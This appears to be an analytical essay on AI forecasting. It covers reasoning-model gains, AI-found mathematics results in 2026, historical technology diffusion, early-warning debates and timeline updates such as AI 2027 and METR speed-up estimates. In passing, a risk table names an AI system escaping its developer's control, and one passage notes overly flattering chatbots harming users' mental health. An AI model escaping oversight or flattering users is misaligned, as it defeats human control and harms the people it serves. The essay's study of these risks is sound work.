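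### Reasoning models as an old idea

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning is much older than language models. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from its own games in the 1950s, and a general method for applying reinforcement learning to neural networks dates from 1992. Using it on hard reasoning problems was a latent idea because it needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Training has plenty of correct attempts to reinforce if one in six is right, but almost none if only one in 10,000 is.

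Once language models were good enough, scores on mathematics and programming contests rose very quickly. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared its first reasoning model, o1, with its earlier model GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a cleaner comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
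| AIME 2024, a US school mathematics contest: GPT-4o and o1 | 12% | 74% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rank among human entrants: GPT-4o and o1 | 11th percentile | 89th percentile |
| AIME 2024: DeepSeek's model before and after training | 15.6% | 71.0% |

DeepSeek also reported that the method had not meaningfully improved AIME scores when it tried it on two smaller models. This supports the view that the method depended on a strong base model. If such models first became available with GPT-4 in March 2023, the invention lag until o1 was about 18 months. Compute growing 4.1-fold a year increases about eightfold in that time, so there was some surplus compute, but not a huge amount.

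On broader measures, progress sped up somewhat with reasoning models, but there was no very large jump. Epoch AI's index began to rise faster, and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, doubled more often. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that greatly expanded reinforcement learning would produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes.

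We should expect this pattern from a latent idea whose input improves gradually. The gains were also uneven, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was right.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest recent case for jumps. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample discovered by AI had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

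Of these advances, the one in matrix multiplication is the easiest to measure. Multiplying two large tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n* to the power *ω* operations, and mathematicians have spent decades trying to lower *ω*. The lowest known value fell from about 2.3755 in 1990 to about 2.3713 in 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. A second AI-generated proof in November showed that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026).

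From 1990 to 2024, the exponent fell by 0.0042 in 34 years. By AI Impacts' formula, the discontinuity is

(2.3713 − 2.25) / (0.0042 / 34) − 2 ≈ 980 years

Only a few events in AI Impacts' survey were larger, but the size of this discontinuity depends heavily on the trend it is measured against. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.807 in 1969, and progress was much faster before 1990 than after. Measured against a straight line from 1969 to 2024, the discontinuity is only about 13 years. The recent trend is the better comparison because progress had clearly slowed, but the thousand-year figure mostly reflects how little progress there had been since 1990.

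They are also a poor guide to practical value, because the methods differ in overhead. The earlier record methods had so much that nobody used them for real calculations. If overhead were equal, the change in the exponent from 1990 to 2024 would cut the work for tables with 10,000 rows and columns by about 4%, and the new change would cut it about threefold.

The jump in the result does not imply an equal jump in the AI's mathematical ability. A proof with one serious gap doesn't count, so a model can get steadily better at every part of the work and still have no result until it completes the whole proof. The date of a result also depends on when a company tries the problem, how much compute it uses and when it publishes. Nobody has published a full list of the problems that the same systems failed to solve.

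Other evidence suggests that the ability itself rose quickly over about two years. The first reasoning models were solving school contest problems in 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. A better test for a jump would be to give successive models the same open problems and the same amount of compute, and count how many each solves.

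These results also bear on how long good ideas can go unnoticed. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the paper is five pages long. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample to that conjecture is extremely quick to check but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

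Experts had looked for answers to both problems for decades, and neither answer needed a new material or instrument. So a simple answer can exist even when many clever people have failed to find it. This makes it somewhat more plausible that researchers have missed a simple and much more efficient learning method, as Byrnes believes. But researchers looking for such a method would probably get more hints along the way than people looking for a counterexample, because a crude version of a good learning method may already be useful, while a nearly correct counterexample is worthless.

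## How fast new technologies spread after they first work

Most inventions change little until many people use them, unlike a mathematical proof, which is finished once somebody has checked it. Aeroplanes and electronic computers both brought sudden jumps in speed, but airlines took about 20 years to offer regular transatlantic flights, and businesses took about as long to adopt computers widely. So AI's abilities could jump while its economic effects arrive slowly. Whether its dangers would also arrive slowly depends on who has to use it before it can cause harm.

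### Two centuries of adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies, including railways, telephones and the internet, took to reach 166 countries. Their "adoption lag" is the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the arrival date from how use grew afterwards. In simplified form, and after allowing for national income, their model is

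log of use = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × log(years since arrival)

The last term rises fast at first and then flattens. Five years after a technology arrives, the term adds four times as much growth a year as it does after twenty years. If use is climbing steeply in one country and leveling off in another, the first country probably started later. By this method, merchant ships with engines arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

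*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) puts the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country at 45 years. An earlier version of the paper put the average at 47 years, with half of the lags under 35. These figures are rough. Comin and Hobijn had to discard about a third of their 1,278 combinations of country and technology, mostly because the model's estimated arrival date was more than ten years before the invention.

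Newer technologies spread faster. For each decade later that somebody invented a technology, countries adopted it 4.3 years sooner on average, and this pattern began long before digital technology. In 2026 Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years:

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years |
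| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

In their overall trend, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, so it halves roughly every 62 years. If the trend continued, a technology invented in 2022 would have a lag of about eight years. But the same calculation gives rich countries longer lags than poor ones for anything invented after about 1980, so it is not a good basis for a forecast.

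The long lags for solar power and electric cars partly reflect the dates chosen. The first silicon solar cells were far too expensive to power a town, so some of the 56 years were spent making them cheaper rather than persuading people to use them. The problem with the shortest lag, for 4G, is that the data include everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it.

After a technology reaches a country, it also has to spread within it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but that the gap in how widely people use them has grown. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do, except for mobile networks.

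### Forty years of electric factories

In 1990 the economist Paul David wrote an essay called "The Dynamo and the Computer" to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. David compared them with the dynamo, or electric generator. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a factory probably first ran machinery on it the next year. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives figures for what followed:

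| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity went from a minor source of power to the main one, but output per hour grew no faster than before. It then rose by 72% in ten years.

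Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, attributes the delay to how factories used electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and the whole network turned all day even if only one machine was working. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Each machine got its own motor only in the last stage, called unit drive.

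Cheaper power gave factories little reason to change. Fuel made up 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so saving a quarter of the coal cut total costs by less than 1%. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

The large gains came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, machines could stand in the order the work passed through them, overhead cranes could move materials, and buildings could be lighter. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same machines and workers. Such reports probably overrepresented satisfied manufacturers and motor sellers, but they show engineers knew about the potential nearly two decades before productivity took off.

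David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why factories were slow to adopt electric power. Many old plants still worked well enough that replacing them would have lost money. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, and an investment boom in the 1920s finally paid for new buildings. Electricity was not the only cause of the surge in productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to prices in about a decade, which gave employers a strong reason to save labor.

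Some evidence suggests that electricity itself raised productivity. David and Wright found that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that factories adopting electricity increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. It links delays in adoption to missing power lines and a lack of finance.

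### Inputs that a working technology still needs

By 1883, the electric motor had all the inputs it needed to work. To get much out of it, factory owners also needed new buildings, cheap power from a grid, and engineers who knew how to lay out a plant without drive shafts. A technology's spread can therefore be delayed even after it works, until the inputs that make it worth using widely are also available.

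Economists call the work of developing these further inputs co-invention. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reviews evidence that co-invention also delayed the benefits of computing. Electronic medical records lowered costs in hospitals that could hire from a large local pool of technology workers, but only after several years. Hospitals without such a pool still had substantially higher costs six years after adopting the records. Another study found that a firm's measured productivity tends to fall after it invests in information technology and to rise later, because the firm spends time and money on changes before they bring benefits.

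A technology can spread slowly and still bring rapid change at the end. The productivity gains of the 1920s would have taken 42 years at the pre-1919 growth rate of about 1.3% a year. Motors had improved and spread for decades while most factories kept their old layouts, so owners who rebuilt could make a large gain at once. Something similar could happen with AI, because a company that takes five years to reorganize its work will finish with much better models than it started with.

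### The case for treating AI as normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect AI to spread slowly. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not calling AI unimportant. In slides of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

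Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides technological progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and finally organizations, laws and habits adapt. Later stages depend on earlier ones, but researchers also need to learn from use, so slow adoption slows invention too. The program AlphaZero needed only about three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, while Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about 20 years to develop because they have to learn on real roads.

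Laboratory tests can also miss serious faults. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can far surpass people on relatively few real-world mental tasks. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 make that claim look weaker. But their argument about diffusion can hold even if the claim is wrong, because hospitals may still need time to test a brilliant system, and managers may need time to redesign jobs.

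In reply, oliviahelens grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The early years of adoption may therefore look much the same whichever side is right.

### How fast people and firms have taken up AI

Another reply is that AI doesn't need to wait for new infrastructure. Electric motors needed power lines and cars needed roads, but a chatbot can reach anyone with a phone and an internet connection. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might also adapt itself to existing jobs, so people would have less to reorganize. If so, AI could do some of the co-invention itself.

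Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can have access to a technology without using it much. In a US survey from August 2024, 40% of adults used generative AI, compared with 20% who used personal computers three years after those went on general sale. But workers used AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Assuming that AI makes those hours about a quarter more productive, the survey's economists estimated that it raised labor productivity by 0.1% to 0.9%.

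A follow-up survey in August 2025 found that just over half of adults used generative AI, and that workers used it during 5.7% of working hours. Workers reported saving time equal to 1.6% of all hours worked, which is less than US productivity usually grows in a year. Firms were further behind, with only about one in ten reporting in US Census Bureau surveys that year that they used AI to produce goods or services.

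These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the size of the effect so far, but not their view of its speed. Electric motors took 16 years to reach 5% of factory power, while AI reached a similar share of working hours less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The two shares measure different things. But if the later stages sped up by the same factor, AI would reach half of working hours around 2029, and a surge like that of the 1920s could begin then. This is a guess, because existing networks may shorten the reorganization of work less than they shorten the other stages.

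There is little evidence on how long reorganizing takes. Microsoft's *AI at work* describes a three-week program in which product teams stopped their normal work to map out their tasks and redesign them around AI. Three weeks is far less time than it takes to rebuild a factory. However, Microsoft sells AI tools, and its teams had coaches and unusually relevant skills. Microsoft also says software development is well ahead of other kinds of work.

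Some of the delay also comes from what AI still can't do. Most of the answers in the MIT task study were usable, but models fell short of an employee in Epoch AI's tests. A firm that needs the whole job done may therefore be right to wait.

### Developers can use AI first

Average adoption rates are a poor guide to how quickly AI laboratories use their own models. A developer can give a new model to its staff before selling it. It doesn't have to persuade customers, negotiate contracts or wait for regulatory approval, and its researchers can write whatever tools the model needs. Much of their work is code, which a computer can test within minutes, so they also depend less on the slow feedback that held back self-driving cars.

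The evidence from 2026 fits this. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, then AI was already having a large effect inside one company while its effects on the whole economy were still hard to find.

Developers still need other inputs, mainly computing power for experiments. This need could limit how much AI speeds up their research, but they already own or rent a lot of computing power. The normal-technology argument is therefore weakest for AI research, where faster progress would matter most, because that research could speed up for years while most offices change very little.

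### Harms that need only one user

A dangerous capability may not have to spread to do harm. The United States had made only a handful of atomic bombs when it destroyed two cities with them in 1945. Similarly, a single group could use AI for a cyberattack before most businesses have adopted the technology.

But attackers can also lack inputs. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skills as well as instructions. A cyberattack needs a computer and a target but far fewer other inputs, so a new AI capability could lead to harm sooner through cyberattacks.

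Other harms need many users but few changes to organizations. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that most observers did not expect AI companions to become popular or overly flattering chatbots to harm some users' mental health. Both happened within a few years of ChatGPT's release, because people can start talking to a chatbot without redesigning anything.

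How much protection slow diffusion gives therefore varies a good deal:

| Risk | Who has to use AI | Does slow diffusion delay it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Widespread job losses | Many employers | Yes, probably by years |
| Hospitals or power grids that depend on unreliable AI | Many institutions | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Many individuals | Only a little |
| AI research that speeds itself up | A few developers | Hardly at all |
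| A system that escapes its developer's control | One developer | No |
| A cyberattack or weapon made with AI | One attacker | No, though a lack of materials or skills might |

Slow diffusion can even increase the danger from attackers, because defense usually requires many people to act. One attacker can exploit a software flaw as soon as AI finds it, but every organization that runs the software has to install the fix. This partly supports Narayanan's advice to improve society's resilience and help AI spread. Narayanan also argues that restricting AI to a few trusted parties makes shocks more sudden. If the restriction failed, people could face several years of progress at once, as with a pause overhang. But wider access helps attackers too, so the advice is much more convincing for tools that repair software than for models that can help someone make a weapon.

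## How much warning people had

Slow diffusion can't replace early warning of harms that need only one user. How much warning people had of past technologies depends on what one counts as the signal:

| Signal | Powered flight, useful by 1905 | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Neural networks for photographs, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody states the idea | 106 years | 12 years | 23 years |
| The last enabling input arrives | 12 years | 7 years | 3 years |
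| An early version works | 2 years | 3 years, but in secret | 2 years |
| Most outsiders accept it | 3 years too late | No warning | Up to 2 years too late |

The early versions are the Wrights' first powered flight in 1903, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942, and the deep networks that read digits in 2010. For neural networks, the idea dates from LeCun's 1989 digit reader, and the last input it needed was the 2009 ImageNet collection.

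The earliest signals gave people the most time to prepare but the least information about when the technology would arrive. Nobody could tell from Cayley's design whether flight was ten years away or two hundred. A working early version was much better evidence, but it gave only two or three years' warning, and only to people who heard about it and believed it. The arrival of the last necessary input is also much easier to spot in hindsight, since nobody in 1893 announced that engines had become light enough for flight.

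### What people said about flight

Wilbur Wright made the best-known bad forecast about flight. By his own account, he told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years, and the two of them flew two years later. He described the forecast in a speech in Paris on November 5, 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces.

This was his memory of a private remark, and other versions differ. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered the phrase as "not within a thousand years". The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives the same two versions. In all the accounts, Wilbur was discouraged after the 1901 glider produced too little lift, but the number of years is unreliable.

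Wright took a quite different view in public. In the Chicago lecture of September 18, 1901, only weeks after leaving the camp, he named balance and steering as the one big problem left. He had largely identified what was missing while badly misjudging the date. Even Chanute, who knew how fast engines were improving and had just visited the brothers' camp, said only that there was "some hope" of people eventually flying "for some limited purposes".

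Newspapers were more dismissive. On October 9, 1903, two days after Langley's first crash, the New York Times editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* suggested that a working machine might take "from one million to ten million years". That same day, Orville wrote in his diary that he and Wilbur had begun assembling their machine, which they flew ten weeks later. The editorial was mockery, not a serious forecast, but it reflected a common view. Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* quotes a 1909 deposition in which Wilbur recalled that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility".

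Doubts about the Wright brothers' first flights lasted until Wilbur flew in public in France in 1908. The Henry Ford's *The Wrights* attributes these doubts to the brothers' secrecy. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, argues that the brothers were not secretive and that journalists couldn't believe the news.

Rivals took the Wright brothers' first flight more seriously. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute passed on a letter that the French experimenter Ferdinand Ferber wrote in early 1904. Within weeks of the flight, Ferber knew the machine's weight, wing area and horsepower. He thought the flight was less wonderful than people claimed, but "a new fact", and he expected to have six months before the brothers resumed.

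Ferber and two other French enthusiasts then predicted that somebody in France would surpass the Wrights within three months. Two years later nobody had, as Wright noted in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*. He expected an independent solution to take at least five years. That estimate was probably too long, since Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometer in January 1908, just over four years after the Wrights' first flight. But French builders had learned something about the Wrights' methods by then, so it is hard to call their solution independent.

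Orville was also too cautious about the Atlantic. Century Ireland's *Orville Wright dismisses prospect of transatlantic flight* reports that in February 1914 he called people planning the crossing "absolutely foolish" because, he said, no engine could stand 17 or 18 hours at more than 100 miles per hour. He may well have been right about the engines of 1914, but engines improved enormously during the First World War, and Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919.

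### What physicists said about the bomb

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". Leo Szilard took this as a challenge and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020) examines how Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord use this story as evidence that experts forecast technology badly.

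Aird finds the story of Rutherford and Szilard less clear than it looks. Rutherford's confidence annoyed Szilard into looking for a method, so his forecast helped bring about the invention he had dismissed. The exact date of Szilard's idea is uncertain, and Rutherford may have been hiding his real opinion because he feared a weapon. A reader replied that if dismissing an invention can bring it about, technology is even harder to predict than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest. This seems right, but it doesn't show that experts are usually wrong.

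In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it. Less than four years later, Fermi's reactor was running. Aird points out that events given a ten percent chance should happen about one time in ten, so one surprise is weak evidence of bad judgment. But people who heard only "remote possibility" got much less warning than Fermi could have given them.

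The story comes from Szilard's later recollections, so the exact words are uncertain. Yudkowsky adds that as late as 1940, Fermi estimated that useful nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits he did not keep the source.

Secrecy then reduced the warning for almost everyone. American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940, and most people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know its purpose. Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president in April 1945, three months before the first test. Still, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programs, and Soviet leaders knew of the German and American ones. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, took this as a sign of secret work, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

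In 2020, Aird considered AI development far more open than the Manhattan Project. That contrast is weaker now because companies leave some of the best evidence of their progress out of public reports.

### The fire-alarm debate

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues from cases like these that nobody should wait for a clear sign before preparing for AGI. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. About 75% of students reported the smoke when they were alone, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

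Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He expects nothing like this for AGI. Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so most others will underestimate how close AGI is. Researchers also judge how far off it is by how hard their work feels with present tools, but better tools can make a field's hardest problems routine within about five years. And an impressive result can always mean that the task was easier than people thought, as when Deep Blue beat Kasparov and people learned as much about chess as about AI.

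Grace (2021) replies in *Beyond fire alarms* that hardly any danger, even fire, has a fire alarm in this sense. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a student sitting with actors stayed put even though a real alarm was ringing. Grace suspects that alarms help mostly by waking people or giving them an excuse to leave. People became worried about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA without a single decisive moment. A few spoke up, others looked into it, and concern grew. Grace accepts that embarrassment slows this process but doesn't think it stops it.

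Yudkowsky says there will be no fire alarm short of a running AGI. The history of flight supports an even stronger claim, because for years even a working aeroplane did not convince most people. The atomic bomb fits Grace's account better, at least for governments. Several started programs on uncertain evidence after small groups of scientists persuaded officials. The public went through no such gradual process because it had no evidence to discuss.

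The bombing of Hiroshima was the closest thing to a warning for the whole world, but even an event that makes a danger obvious may not produce agreement on what to do. Grace notes that Japan still had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

AI has already passed several proposed alarms. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* mentions chess, Go, art and the Turing test, none of which persuaded people in general that AGI was near. It gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a typical example of a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, but people kept arguing about whether AGI was near. In 2026, people still proposed ways to pace AI development, so concern can lead to action without an agreed alarm, as Grace expected.

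Fire alarms are rare, but lacking one can still be harmful, because gradual concern helps only if it grows faster than the danger. Grace also observes that people install fire alarms in advance, when doing so won't make anyone look frightened. A government or company could similarly decide now what it will do if a particular measurement passes a set level. This avoids some of the embarrassment of looking frightened, but somebody still has to choose the measurement.

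### Famous mistakes are a biased sample

Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, a typical collection of failed forecasts, includes the physicist Lord Kelvin, the New York Times and Wilbur Wright. Publications rarely compile similar lists of people who correctly said that something was fifty years away.

Ord and Yudkowsky use the same few cases. Aird objects that these cases show confident experts can be wrong, but not how often. Somebody looking for four striking mistakes could probably find them whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

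Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He agrees that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but he argues that listeners learn nothing from the phrase because people say it whether the technology is near or far. To test that, we would need to know how often experts say it in each case. The famous mistakes show only that they sometimes say it when the technology is near. Suppose experts say "fifty years" in 80% of cases when a technology really is that far away, and in 40% of cases when it is two years away. Hearing the phrase should then double the odds that the technology is far away. If both figures are 80%, hearing it should not change the odds.

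### Early optimism about AI

Some early AI forecasts erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced many old forecasts to their original sources. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would bring explosive progress in science by 1978. By 1970, he had moved the expected date of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

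In 1972, the earliest known survey of experts asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would have adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, in more than 50. The 20-year forecast was too early.

Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate this early hype. Simon's often-quoted claim that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do came with a passage on the jobs people would keep. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting human-level intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The article had other serious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". So the famous quotations are unreliable evidence of both excessive optimism and excessive doubt.

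After about 1973, few experts suggested that human-level AI might arrive fairly soon. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. Muehlhauser therefore gives little support to the idea that experts have promised human-level AI every decade and always been wrong.

### Forecasts with scores

Recent forecasters have often given numbers and dates, which makes their errors easier to measure. In 2021, paid forecasters expected the best AI to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of school contest problems, by mid-2022 and about half by 2025. The best AI solved half in mid-2022.

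In early 2022, Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both men had thought that outcome unlikely. The result favors Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's, but only by a factor of about two.

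*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made the opposite error. In its detailed scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Data up to July 2026 raised this to about 75%, which means a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 months.

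The score depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while individual predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors graded their own predictions, but most were specific enough for others to check.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened | Direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | By 1967 | 1997 | Too early by 30 years |
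| Good, 1962: explosive progress in science | 1978 | Not by then | Too early |
| Paid forecasters, 2021: half of MATH | 2025 | 2022 | Too late by 3 years |
| Christiano, 2022: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% chance | Gold in 2025 | Too cautious |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: measurable progress | Full pace | About 75% of that pace | Too early |
| Kokotajlo's model, August 2026: AI speeds up progress at least 1.7-fold by November | Under 4% chance | METR's figures imply about 1.7-fold | Too cautious |

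Until about 1973, mistaken forecasts about AI mostly predicted progress too early, while some prominent ones in 2021 and 2022 predicted it too late. Since 2025, the same forecasters have overestimated progress on some measures and underestimated it on others. Forecasts about machine-learned weather models were also too cautious. These few forecasts can't establish a general bias, but they give no reason to assume that AI always arrives later than people predict.

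### The November 2026 update

The last row of the table comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group has moved its dates both earlier and later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

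The larger change came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied mainly on METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR combined many test results into one index, which had been rising by about 15 points a year and rose by about 29 a year after October 2025, or 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

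METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. That implies a speed-up due to AI of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. The speed-up is also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although test scores had been behind it.

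The update reports that all its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this as the point when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of reaching it before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

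Extrapolating the recent trend gives the second half of 2027, while extrapolating staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's own model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. But several of these methods rely on the same METR assessment or on Anthropic's own figures, so the estimates are not independent. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates will be too early.

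Nobody can tell yet whether these forecasts are right. If they are, a reader who took *AI 2027* seriously in April 2025 had at least a year and a half of warning, while one who waited for the November update had at most about 14 months.

### Watching an input or asking experts

For a latent idea that lacks a measurable input, watching the input is probably the better method. A forecaster needs its growth rate and a rough idea of how much is enough. If the estimate of how much is enough is wrong by a factor *f*, and the input grows by a factor *g* a year, then

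error in the date = log *f* / log *g*

Engines improved by about 13% a year before the first flights, so a twofold error about the engine an aeroplane needed would have moved the predicted date by almost six years. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a twofold error about the compute AI needs moves the predicted date by only six months, and a thousandfold error moves it by about five years. Fast growth therefore makes compute a useful guide to timing even when people know little about how much AI needs.

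This method would have corrected much of the early AI researchers' optimism. A typical AI machine in the 1970s ran at 1 MIPS, about 27 doublings short of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec estimated for a brain. Allowing two years per doubling, a forecaster in 1970 would have arrived at roughly 2023. This calculation benefits from hindsight and assumes that computing power was the main thing missing, but Moravec arrived at a similar date in 1998.

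An input can still mislead forecasters. Chanute knew the trend in engines, but he couldn't use it to predict when somebody would learn to control an aeroplane. Orville Wright judged the Atlantic crossing by the engines of 1914 rather than by how quickly they might improve. A trend is also hard to use when nobody knows what level matters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had this trouble with METR's time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because it is unclear how long a task an automated coder must be able to do. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up programmers, because that is closer to what they want to predict.

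Experts have a poor record of predicting dates, partly because small changes in a question's wording can produce very different answers. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers that Yudkowsky cites, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A different random group was asked about automating every occupation, and its forecast reached 50% only after 121 years. Machines that can do every task could also do every job, so at least one of these answers must be badly wrong.

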